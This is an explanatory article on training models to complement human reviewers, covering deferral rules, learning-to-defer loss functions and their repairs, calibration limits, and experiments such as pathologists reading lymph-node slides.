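# Training models to complement a human reviewer rather than to maximize their own accuracy

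## Why the most accurate model may not make the most accurate team

Many machine-learning models work alongside a human reviewer, who checks their output or makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already scored, a moderator rules on a post that a classifier has flagged, or a rater judges whether a chatbot's answer is correct. Developers usually train the model to make as few errors as possible by itself, but they can instead train it to minimize the errors that remain after it and the reviewer work together. This can produce a different model, because a model's mistakes do little harm on cases the reviewer will handle well anyway.

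Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that models should be trained to improve the team's results. They compared this to tennis, where the best-ranked player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. They studied a reviewer who either accepts a model's recommendation or puts effort into solving the task from scratch. The model's accuracy then matters only on the recommendations the reviewer accepts, so a developer can accept lower accuracy on the rest.

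### Three ways to share the work

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes most human-AI teams as variants of three arrangements: the reviewer and the model divide the cases, the model assists the reviewer, or the team combines their two answers.

When a model and a reviewer divide the cases, a deferral rule sends each case to one of them, and that one decides it alone. Online content moderation often works this way, with a model catching the obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and the deferred set is the cases sent to the reviewer. Team accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly. High coverage saves the reviewer time, but no one checks the cases the model decides, so its mistakes there go uncorrected.

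Under assistance, the reviewer decides every case after seeing the model's output or evidence. A rule may still select what the reviewer sees, as in the system that *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes. The typical danger is over-reliance, or automation bias, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong output from the model in a case they would have decided correctly unaided.

In a combination, the reviewer and the model both answer every case, and a formula or another model merges their answers. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a project that identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. As with assistance, the reviewer still has to look at every case.

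The arrangement also affects what the reviewer practises. A reviewer who stops seeing a kind of case, or only sees it with an answer attached, may lose the ability to judge it, which is known as deskilling.

### How much a team can gain

A team shows complementarity when it is more accurate than both the reviewer alone and the model alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines this formally as the team having a lower measured loss than the smaller of its two members' losses. The paper also points out that this definition requires little. A gain of any size counts, however much effort it takes, and two poor performers qualify if they do slightly better together. No one can check for complementarity at the moment of decision, because the calculation requires the correct answers.

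How large the gain can be depends on where the errors fall. Suppose that someone has recorded the reviewer's answer, the model's answer and the truth for a set of cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give names to the two kinds of disagreement. The opportunity is the share of cases where the reviewer is right and the model wrong, so that handing the case to the reviewer would correct an error. The risk is the share where the model is right and the reviewer wrong, so that handing the case over would spoil a correct answer. An oracle is an imaginary deferral rule that picks a correct answer whenever either party has one. Write B for the share of cases that both get right. Then:

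- the model's accuracy is B + risk;
- the reviewer's accuracy is B + opportunity;
- the oracle's accuracy is B + opportunity + risk.

The oracle therefore beats the model by exactly the opportunity, and beats the reviewer by exactly the risk. If the model is the better party, the risk must be the larger number, and the oracle's lead over the model is the opportunity. If the reviewer is better, the lead is the risk. Either way, the gain over the better party equals the smaller of opportunity and risk. If a reviewer can correct the model on only 1% of cases, no deferral rule can lift the team more than one point above the model. (Shi and colleagues measured both shares at above 12% when small panels of people and a model answered the same 3,957 questions on tasks relevant to AI safety.)

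Accuracy alone does not determine these shares. Suppose a reviewer and a model are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the opportunity is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If they err on exactly the same cases, it is zero. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes parties with strongly correlated errors as sharing blind spots. A blind spot is a kind of case on which a given reviewer errs unusually often. Some sharing seems normal. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared forecasts by people and by large language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to look for factors others may have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

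Under assistance, no deferral rule decides whose answer to use, so the reviewer has to choose. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when this makes the team more accurate on yes-or-no decisions, assuming the reviewer never departs from an answer on which both parties agree. The team beats the model only if the reviewer is right more often than wrong when overruling it. The team beats the unaided reviewer only if the reviewer is right more often than wrong when switching to the model's answer. If both conditions hold, the team beats both.

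Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered, saw a model's output (often simulated) and then answered again. They found complementarity in three. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong model erodes human correction. Their counts fit that explanation poorly. Radiologists reading knee scans abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one 21 times but kept a wrong answer despite the model's correct one 238 times. The imbalance was in the same direction in all four studies, so over-reliance was a smaller problem there than under-reliance.

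### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 are of a common kind and 200 are of a rare kind. The reviewer is right on 95% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones. A developer can supply either of two models.

| | Common cases (80%) | Rare cases (20%) | Accuracy alone | Best division with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 95% | 60% | 88.0% | |
| Model 1 | 96% | 70% | 90.8% | 90.8%: the model takes everything |
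| Model 2 | 88% | 90% | 88.4% | 94.0%: the reviewer takes common cases, the model rare ones |

Model 1 is more accurate than the reviewer on both common and rare cases, so sending either kind to the reviewer adds errors. The best division gives every case to Model 1, which makes 92 errors. Model 2 alone makes 116 errors, only slightly fewer than the reviewer's 120, but 96 of them are on common cases, where the reviewer is strong. If the reviewer takes the common cases and Model 2 takes the rare ones, the team makes 40 + 20 = 60 errors, fewer than the best team with Model 1, even though Model 2 is less accurate on its own.

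Model 2 makes more work for the reviewer. Coverage drops from 100% with Model 1 to 20% with Model 2, so the reviewer reads 800 cases to prevent 32 errors. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is.

The example also shows how far a real rule can fall short of an oracle. Suppose the reviewer's and the model's errors are independent within each kind of case. With Model 1, the opportunity is 6.6% and the risk 9.4%, so an oracle would reach 97.4%. A rule based only on the kind of case gains none of those 6.6 points, because Model 1 is more likely than the reviewer to be right on both kinds. With Model 2, the opportunity is 10.3% and the risk 10.7%, and dividing the cases by kind gains 5.6 of the 10.3 points.

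The argument for fitting a model to its reviewer assumes that limited data, capacity or training effort forces the developer to give up accuracy on one kind of case to gain it on another. Without that trade-off, the developer could build a model with Model 1's 96% accuracy on common cases and Model 2's 90% on rare ones. That model would score 94.8% alone, above the best team in the table, and there would be no reason to defer any cases to this reviewer. Bansal and colleagues similarly say that training for accuracy alone may hurt the team when the range of functions a model can learn is restricted.

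Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, found the same reversal in a test with photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. They simulated human decisions from real annotations, and these simulated people were right 65.1% of the time unaided. A model trained for its own accuracy scored 69.9% alone, and the simulated people scored 69.1% with its advice. A model trained on the team's result scored only 65.0% alone, but the team reached 70.9%. That was only one percentage point better than the more accurate model alone, and the researchers had stopped training early to leave room for a human contribution.

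### What the result depends on

The 94% depends on four conditions. Someone must have measured the reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case, which is hardest for rare kinds because there are few records of them. That accuracy must also stay the same, but a reviewer's skill can change when the workload changes. The model must be weak on a different kind of case from the reviewer, and Model 1 doesn't meet this condition. Finally, the deferral rule must identify the kind of case before anyone knows the answer.

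The team's accuracy depends on how well the rule recognises each kind of case in advance. Suppose it mistakes a fraction e of each kind for the other. A common case sent to Model 2 by mistake has an 88% chance of a right answer instead of 95%, and a rare case sent to the reviewer by mistake has a 60% chance instead of 90%. Team accuracy is then 94 − 11.6e per cent, so the team does worse than Model 1 alone once the rule misdirects more than about 28% of cases.

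Developers often base such rules on the model's stated confidence, which they want to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. But calibration alone is not enough. If Model 2 gave every answer a confidence of 88.4%, it would be calibrated on average, but its confidence wouldn't help decide which answers to send to the reviewer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that the deferral rule needs calibration fine enough to identify where the model is better and where the reviewer is. This requirement becomes stricter as the reviewer's expertise grows, and impossible to meet when the reviewer relies on information the system cannot observe, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient. Yet such information is often why a reviewer can outperform a well-trained model.

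### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a model that leaves some cases undecided is much older than the idea of fitting a model to a reviewer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, sought the design for a machine reading printed characters that would make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates. The resulting rule, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Developers can set the threshold by assigning a penalty to each rejection. Or, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains, they can fix the share of cases the model should decide and minimise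 errors on those cases.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two grounds for rejection in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. A case may be ambiguous, lying in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. They note that a human expert could take over in both situations. But both grounds concern only the model and don't take account of how well the expert will do.

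In the worked example, Model 1 has the lowest confidence on the rare cases, so a threshold anywhere between 70% and 96% sends all 200 of them to the reviewer. The reviewer gets 60% of them right, while the model would have gotten 70% right. Reviewing these cases takes the reviewer's time, adds 20 errors, and lowers team accuracy from 90.8% to 88.8%.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) addressed this gap with a method called learning to defer, which trains a model together with a rule that decides which cases go to the reviewer, taking the reviewer's own errors into account. The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented form. A reject option passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. On illnesses the doctor knows well, it should defer more often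 than its own uncertainty would suggest. Madras and colleagues also proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the reviewer has the same expected loss on every case. Their method replaces the fixed penalty for rejecting a case with the reviewer's actual loss on that case.

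## Learning to defer: the loss function and what it changes in the model

Madras and colleagues showed why a deferral rule should take the reviewer's errors into account. But the loss they trained with does not always lead to the best division of cases between model and reviewer, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a loss that does, and most later methods are variations on it.

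### From recorded answers to a loss

The training data consist of triples (x, y, m), where x is a case, y its true label and m the reviewer's answer. From these the developer trains a classifier, which picks one of K labels, and a deferral rule. On each triple, the team's loss is:

- 1 if the model decides and its label differs from y;
- 1 if the reviewer decides and m differs from y;
- 0 otherwise.

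The average of this 0-1 loss is the team's error rate. Mozannar and Sontag also allow other losses, such as one that includes a fixed penalty for using the reviewer's time.

The optimal classifier picks the most likely label given what the model can observe, and the optimal deferral rule passes a case to the reviewer if the reviewer is at least as likely to be correct as that label. Suppose the model's best label has a probability of 0.7 and the reviewer is right with a probability of 0.8. The model would err 30% of the time and the reviewer 20%, so the model should defer. If the reviewer's probability were only 0.6, the model should decide.

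Developers cannot train a neural network on the 0-1 loss directly. Training makes small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A small change usually alters no decision, so the 0-1 loss stays flat and then jumps when a decision flips. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss that should lead to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag build their surrogate by treating "defer" as one more label. The network produces K + 1 scores, and a softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1: p(1) to p(K) for the labels and p(defer) for deferral. The system follows the largest. The loss on one triple is

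−log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer),

where [m = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the true label's output rises. The second falls as the deferral output rises, but it counts only if the reviewer was right. When the reviewer was wrong, only the first term remains, and raising p(y) leaves less for p(defer). When the reviewer was right, both terms pull on the same fixed total, so the balance depends on how often the reviewer is right about cases like this one.

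If the reviewer is right with probability a, the average loss on a case is lowest when each label's output equals its true probability divided by 1 + a and the deferral output equals a/(1 + a). In the example above, a is 0.8. If there are three labels with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing by 1.8 gives outputs of 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the labels and 0.44 for deferral, so the system defers. Because all the outputs have the same divisor, the largest one always corresponds to the option most likely to be correct.

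A surrogate loss is consistent if any function that minimises it, out of all possible functions, also minimises the team's error rate. Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer with more than two labels.

### When the reviewer changes the model itself

The optimal classifier does not depend on the reviewer. It predicts the most probable label for every case, including those deferred to the reviewer. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any function, changing the reviewer would change only the deferral rule, and there would be no reason to build a specialised model like Model 2 in the worked example.

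Under those ideal conditions, deferring would help only where the reviewer has information that is not in the model's input. If the best label has a probability of 0.7 given the image, nobody working from the image alone can be right more than 70% of the time. A reviewer who reaches 80% must also be using other information, such as the patient's history.

Specialising helps when a model cannot learn to classify every case well. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary, and a reviewer who is perfect on the larger group. A line fitted to all the cases is likely to separate the labels badly in both groups. The team does as well as possible if the line is fitted only to the smaller group and the deferral rule sends the larger group to the reviewer. A developer who trains the classifier first and adds the deferral rule afterwards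 will miss this solution.

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) worked out how much more error such staged training can produce than joint training. They measured the richness of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For any class of classifiers with VC dimension d, there is a combination of data and reviewer on which staged training adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the team's error rate. A linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11, so in the worst case staged training adds at least 8 percentage points. They also proved that, for the best choice of model classes, the added error is at most the deferral rule's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. The possible benefit of joint training therefore shrinks as the classifier becomes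 richer. These worst-case results don't predict the gap on an ordinary task.

A consistent loss does not guarantee that a model with limited capacity will specialise. Mozannar and Sontag multiplied the first term of the loss by a weight, α, on cases the reviewer got right. Setting α = 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while at α = 0 the classifier learns labels only from cases the reviewer got wrong. They trained linear models on 200 randomly generated two-group datasets. With α = 0, the classifier and reviewer together were 6.4 points more accurate than a baseline that trained the classifier separately and compared confidence to decide when to defer. With α = 0.5 or 1, they did no better than that baseline. Only α = 1 is provably consistent, but the proof assumes a model that can represent any function, which linear models cannot.

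### Experiments with simulated reviewers

Neither of the two founding papers tested its method with human decision-makers. Madras and colleagues found real decisions hard to obtain, so they trained a second neural network to simulate the reviewer and gave it information that the model lacked. They used the COMPAS dataset to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, and the Heritage Health dataset to predict whether a patient had other serious illnesses. The simulated reviewer erred on 24% of COMPAS cases and 16% of health cases, compared with 29% and 21% for a model alone. Its advantage on COMPAS was artificial, because the extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which gave away the answer in those cases.

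They also created an inconsistent reviewer by flipping its answers on younger defendants or male patients with a probability of 30%, which made the reviewer less accurate overall than the model. On COMPAS, learning to defer was more accurate than a reject option at every deferral rate, and the best teams of model and reviewer outperformed either alone. The system sent the reviewer more cases from the group on which the reviewer was reliable. In another test with a strongly biased reviewer, the system partly offset the bias by deferring at different rates for different groups.

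Mozannar and Sontag ran most of their image tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated reviewer knew the first k classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. The new loss beat the separately trained baseline by an average of 1.0 point. The advantage was much larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a reviewer who knew five classes, the classifier and reviewer together scored 70.1%, against 62.3% for the baseline. The model trained with their version of Madras and colleagues' loss never learned to defer on this task, because the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed constant.

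In a more realistic test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator using CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of 10,000 images. The simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time. Together, the model and annotator reached 96.3% accuracy with the new loss and 95.1% with the baseline, which was no better than the annotator alone. But the new loss required the annotator to label more than twice as many images, 48% compared with 21% under the baseline.

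The new loss improved only slightly on the baseline in a test on 24,783 tweets, some of them hate speech or offensive language. With a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, the new loss scored 92.9% and the baseline 92.4%. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than others, with a gap of 0.23 between the two false positive rates. The gap grew to 0.45 when the baseline paired the classifier with a reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets, so a fair reviewer does not ensure a fair team. The new loss did not significantly reduce this discrimination.

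On chest X-rays, a simulated radiologist was more accurate when the image showed a support device. The new loss also did better than the baseline here, and its advantage grew as the radiologist's accuracy became more uneven. In all these tests except CIFAR-10H, the reviewer's weak points followed a simple rule, such as the class of the photograph or the presence of a device, which a network can learn fairly easily. The results therefore show that the method can exploit a known pattern of errors, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find a real reviewer's weak points.

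### Repairs to the loss

The first problem was that the estimated chance that the reviewer is right could exceed 1. At the optimum, this chance equals p(defer) divided by 1 − p(defer). In the example, 0.44/0.56 gives back 0.8. But the softmax allows p(defer) to rise above one half, which makes the estimate greater than 1. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened for 39.4% of the test images in a CIFAR-10 simulation. They replaced the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each label and one for whether the reviewer is right. The resulting loss is also consistent. The average gap between the stated and actual chance that the reviewer was right fell from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and accuracy was similar or better. However, the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

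Ordinary consistency applies when the surrogate is minimised over all possible functions, but people train models from a limited class. Realizable consistency is a guarantee for a particular class. If some classifier and deferral rule in the class would make the team perfect, minimising the surrogate must find a pair that comes as close to perfect as desired. The example with straight boundaries shows why this matters. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a loss based on Madras and colleagues' approach has this property but lacks ordinary consistency. In 2023 Mozannar and other colleagues proposed a realizable-consistent loss but could not establish whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is, in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). Realizable consistency is still a narrow guarantee, since real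 teams can seldom reach zero error.

Reviewer labels are usually scarcer than true labels. A hospital may have thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses but only a few hundred that a particular radiologist has read. Examples of the reviewer's errors are scarcer still. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time makes about 25 errors in 500 cases, and the model has to learn the reviewer's blind spots from those. For CIFAR-10H, Mozannar and Sontag trained a network on 5,000 images with annotator labels to predict where the annotator errs, then used its predictions to fill in the missing labels for 50,000 more. Charusaie and colleagues instead designed a method for choosing which cases the reviewer should label. They also showed that scarcity can favour staged training, which can train the classifier on every case with a true label and needs reviewer labels only for the deferral rule, whereas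 joint training in its basic form can use only cases that have both labels.

#### More reviewers, worse models

Many organisations have several reviewers, and a model can have a separate deferral output for each. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) derived a general family of losses for this setting, which includes Mozannar and Sontag's loss as the special case of one reviewer. They proved bounds on the team's error for restricted classes of models, but these bounds loosen as the number of reviewers grows.

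Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding good reviewers can make the system perform worse, even though it can ignore them. The loss has a term for every reviewer who was right, so at the optimum each label's output equals its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of all the reviewers' accuracies. With one reviewer who is right 80% of the time, labels with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 get outputs of 0.39 and 0.11. With eight such reviewers, the divisor is 7.4 and the outputs are 0.09 and 0.03. The order is still correct, so the loss remains consistent, but the difference is now so small that the classifier struggles to learn it from limited data, which is a form of underfitting. Researchers had seen underfitting with a single reviewer, but only when deferral carried an extra penalty, and the remedies for that case don't work here.

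Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, keeps only one reviewer term per case, the one for the reviewer with the highest current score among those who were right. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated specialists in dog breeds. As the number of specialists rose from 4 to 20, the team's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% under the softmax loss but fell slightly with PiCCE, from 42.1% to 41.3%. They also tested it on two datasets with real annotators. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight raised the error from 15.2% to 16.7% under the softmax loss and lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On Chaoyang, the error rose from 1.3% to 3.4% under the softmax loss, and rose less with the softmax version of PiCCE, from 1.2% to 2.0%.

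Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that PiCCE can train a system to ignore a specialist. When two reviewers are both right about a case, PiCCE raises the higher of their scores and lowers the other, so a small initial lead can grow. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the system trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other reviewers also got right, while the one trained with the researchers' own loss almost always did.

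Their loss trains the classifier with a softmax over the labels alone and uses a separate yes-or-no prediction for each reviewer to estimate whether that reviewer will be right. The system then compares the highest label probability with the highest reviewer probability to decide whether to defer. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated reviewers, the method reached 91.9% accuracy, against 90.8% for a classifier trained alone and 85.9% for PiCCE.

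This repair largely abandons fitting the model to its reviewers. The classifier's part of the loss contains no reviewer answers, so it trains the classifier for its own accuracy, and the reviewers can influence the classifier only through layers that both parts share. This agrees with Charusaie and colleagues' theory that joint training adds little for a large network with plenty of data. Joint training has more to offer the linear models that did best with α = 0. The better approach therefore depends on how far the model is from learning the whole task, and a developer can check which is better by training both ways.

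### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

All these methods need records of the reviewer's answers. Without such records, one could ask the model and the reviewer how confident they are and combine their answers by a fixed rule, such as following the more confident one. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, even if both are perfectly calibrated, any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two alone, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

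Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions where each party states a probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party, in any possible setting. Although this is a low bar, they proved that every reliable rule must always follow the same party, with two exceptions. The rule may depart from that party when it states exactly 50%, which is a trivial tie, or when another party states 0% or 100%, since a calibrated party who is completely certain is always right.

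A constructed example shows why. A model and a reviewer answer the same 150 questions, and each states either 90% or 60% confidence for each answer. In every row of the table, the model and the reviewer each answer "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half.

| What the two parties state | Questions | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, both 90% confident | 90 | both right on 90 | both right on 80 |
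| Same answer, both 60% confident | 40 | both right on 20 | both right on 30 |
| Different answers, model 90% and reviewer 60% confident | 10 | reviewer right on 10 | model right on 10 |
| Different answers, reviewer 90% and model 60% confident | 10 | model right on 10 | reviewer right on 10 |
| **Accuracy of either party alone** | 150 | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| **Accuracy when following the more confident party** | 150 | 110 (73%) | 130 (87%) |

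Both parties are calibrated in both settings. In Setting A, for example, the model is 90% confident on 100 questions and right on 90 of them, and it is 60% confident on 50 questions and right on 30. Yet following the more confident party is worse than either party alone in Setting A and better than both in Setting B. Following the less confident party has the opposite result. The stated confidences and each party's accuracy and calibration are the same in both settings, so none of them determines which rule is better.

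The settings differ in how often the model is right when it and the reviewer disagree. The 90% figure is the model's average accuracy over all the questions on which it is that confident. Among those where the reviewer disagrees, it may be right every time or never. Nalisnick and colleagues' requirement for finer calibration addresses the same problem. To learn which setting they are in, developers need questions with known answers that both the model and the reviewer have answered. In this example, a handful of recorded disagreements would be enough.

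Peng and colleagues identify two features that allow other methods of combining predictions to succeed. The first is independent errors. These explain why a majority vote of many jurors can beat each juror, but nobody can guarantee that a person and a model err independently. The second is knowledge of how often each combination of the parties' answers and the truth occurs. Learning to defer gets this from its triples, because the developer can run the model on every recorded case and see where it errs, where the reviewer errs and where both do. The theorem covers only fixed rules and accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the aim is to state a probability with a small squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities never gives a larger error than the worse party's.

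The records also have to stay accurate. Most of these methods assume that the reviewer's error pattern is fixed, but Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. They point out that a working system can observe the reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it defers. Once the model takes over a kind of case, the developer gets no new triples for it unless the reviewer keeps answering a sample of those cases.

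## Lymph-node slides: training on pathologists' recorded errors

When breast cancer may have spread, surgeons remove the lymph nodes that drain the tumour, and a pathologist searches thin stained slices of them for cancer cells. Most of these nodes contain none, and a deposit can be less than a millimetre across, so the search is tedious and small deposits are easy to miss. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) used this task to test joint training on real pathologists' mistakes instead of a simulated reviewer's.

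### The slides and the recorded answers

The slides came from CAMELYON16, a competition to build software that detects metastases, the deposits a cancer forms away from the original tumour. To imitate a normal working pace, the organisers asked 11 pathologists to read the test slides in about two hours, roughly one minute per slide. They rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than a third of the slides with cancer. Most of the misses were micrometastases, which measure 0.2 to 2 millimetres.

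Wilder and colleagues had panel answers for 127 slides and drew each slide's human answer from them. The correct diagnoses came from pathologists working without a time limit. For pretraining, the researchers used another 270 slides that had diagnoses but no panel answers.

Their system first used a large image network to score small patches of each slide and produce a map of where cancer was likely. Software then reduced the map to a few features, such as the size of the largest suspicious area, and small neural networks made the decisions from those features. Joint training affected only these small networks, so it could change how the system interpreted the map but not the map itself.

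For comparison, the researchers used Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. They trained on 10,000 images and tested on 4,000. The human answer was one volunteer's label, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the truth.

### A loss that includes the cost of asking

In both tasks, the system looks at a case and then either answers or asks the human. The total loss is the error rate plus c times the share of cases on which the system asks, where c is the penalty for each question. If c is 0.1, ten questions add as much to the loss as one mistake.

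Wilder and colleagues compare joint training with staged training, which they call fixed training because the model no longer changes when they fit the query policy, the rule that decides when to ask. To keep the joint loss smooth, the policy outputs a number q between 0 and 1 during training instead of a yes or no. The loss on one case is

ℓ(y, q × h + (1 − q) × m(x)) + c × q,

where ℓ is a standard loss, y is the true label, m(x) holds the model's probabilities for each label, and h puts a probability of 1 on the label the human chose. The first term therefore scores a blend of the human's and the model's answers. Wilder and colleagues also tried scoring the two answers separately and averaging the losses, but training was often unstable.

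The effect on the model is easiest to see with the logarithmic loss from the previous section. Suppose that, on one case, the model raises the probability of the true label from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Recorded human answer | q | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | any value below 1 | 0.59 |

If the human's recorded answer was right and the policy leans strongly towards asking, the improvement barely lowers the loss, so training uses the model's limited capacity elsewhere. If the recorded answer was wrong, the improvement lowers the loss by the full 0.59, as it would if the model worked alone, even where the policy would currently ask. Training with this loss therefore shifts capacity away only from cases the human got right.

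After training, the policy makes a definite choice. It consults the pathologist if q is larger than (1 − q) times the model's highest probability. When q is 0.45, the system consults the pathologist if the model is 70% confident, because 0.55 × 0.7 is about 0.39, but it answers by itself if the model is 90% confident.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

Wilder and colleagues also built a version that estimates the value of the human's answer before asking for it. It uses three networks. The first predicts the true label from the slide, the second predicts the human's answer, and the third predicts the true label from both the slide and the human's answer.

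Suppose the first network gives a slide a 30% chance of containing a metastasis. Without asking a pathologist, the best answer is "no metastasis", which is right 70% of the time. If pathologists detect 60% of the metastases on slides like this and never raise a false alarm, their answers are right on the 70% of slides without a metastasis and on another 18% where they detect one. Following them is therefore right 88% of the time, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 0.18. If pathologists detect only 10% of such metastases, asking raises accuracy by just 0.03. The policy therefore tends not to consult pathologists on the kinds of slides where they miss most metastases, however uncertain the model is.

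Fixed training fits each of the three networks to its own target and then calibrates it. The joint version trains all three on the combined loss, replacing the steps that pick the best option with smooth approximations. It also recalibrates the networks periodically, because the calculation only makes sense if the probabilities are accurate.

### Large gains for small models

The table shows how much joint training reduced total loss compared with fixed training in the value-of-information version, for query costs from 0 to 0.2. A negative number means joint training did worse.

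| Task | Network | Average reduction | Range across query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| Slides | one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Slides | two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Slides | two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0.0% to 2.3% |
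| Slides, missed cancers count double | one layer | 5.1% | −1.3% to 15.2% |
| Slides, missed cancers count double | two layers, 20 units | 1.9% | −0.8% to 4.9% |
| Slides, missed cancers count double | two layers, 50 units | 1.7% | −0.7% to 2.3% |

These are percentages of the total loss, not points of accuracy. If fixed training gives a total loss of 0.10, a 2% reduction brings it to 0.098.

On the slides, the simpler version with the single policy output q gained more from joint training. Joint training cut its loss by up to 20% with one layer and up to 15% with two layers of 20 units, but made no difference with 50 units. When missed cancers counted double, joint training also helped the two-layer networks it had not helped before, by up to 10%. Wilder and colleagues attribute both patterns to the need to trade some errors for others, which matters more when the model is small or some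 errors are much worse than others.

The evidence from the slides is weaker than the evidence from the galaxies. All the Galaxy Zoo differences were statistically significant, as were the slide differences for the simpler version. For the value-of-information version, some slide differences were not significant, and even the largest differences the researchers tested reached only p < 0.15. With 127 slides, a single slide changes the error rate by 0.8 percentage points.

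### Where the errors moved

Wilder and colleagues fitted a decision tree, which splits the slides into groups by simple thresholds on their features, to find where the panel went wrong. Two features were enough to isolate a region with 10% of the slides but over 68% of the human errors, so errors were about 19 times as common there as on the other slides. Given the panel's overall error rate, its members were probably wrong about most of the slides in this region.

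The model from fixed training had an error rate of 0.29 in the region, and the jointly trained model made no errors there. In exchange, it made more errors in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training reduced total loss by 2%.

This is the clearest example of a model adapting to real reviewers' blind spots, but it involves very few slides. A tenth of the 127 slides is about 13, and 29% of 13 is about four. The researchers also chose the region by fitting a tree to the panel's errors, so on new slides the errors would probably be less concentrated there. The networks had two layers of 50 units, and joint training reduced the total loss least at that size, so two models can have almost the same total loss and still make their mistakes on different slides.

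The Galaxy Zoo results showed a similar shift on a larger test set. The jointly trained system consulted the volunteers less often on the most common class, which was easy for the model, and more often on the classes that were hard for it. On one of these hard classes, the jointly trained model was worse than the fixed one when used alone but better when combined with the volunteers. The small increase in questions did not fully explain this improvement.

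A jointly trained model is therefore safe only under the division of work that its training assumed. Joint training made the model worse on the slides that pathologists read almost perfectly. If a laboratory stopped having pathologists read those slides in order to save time, it would do better with the model from fixed training.

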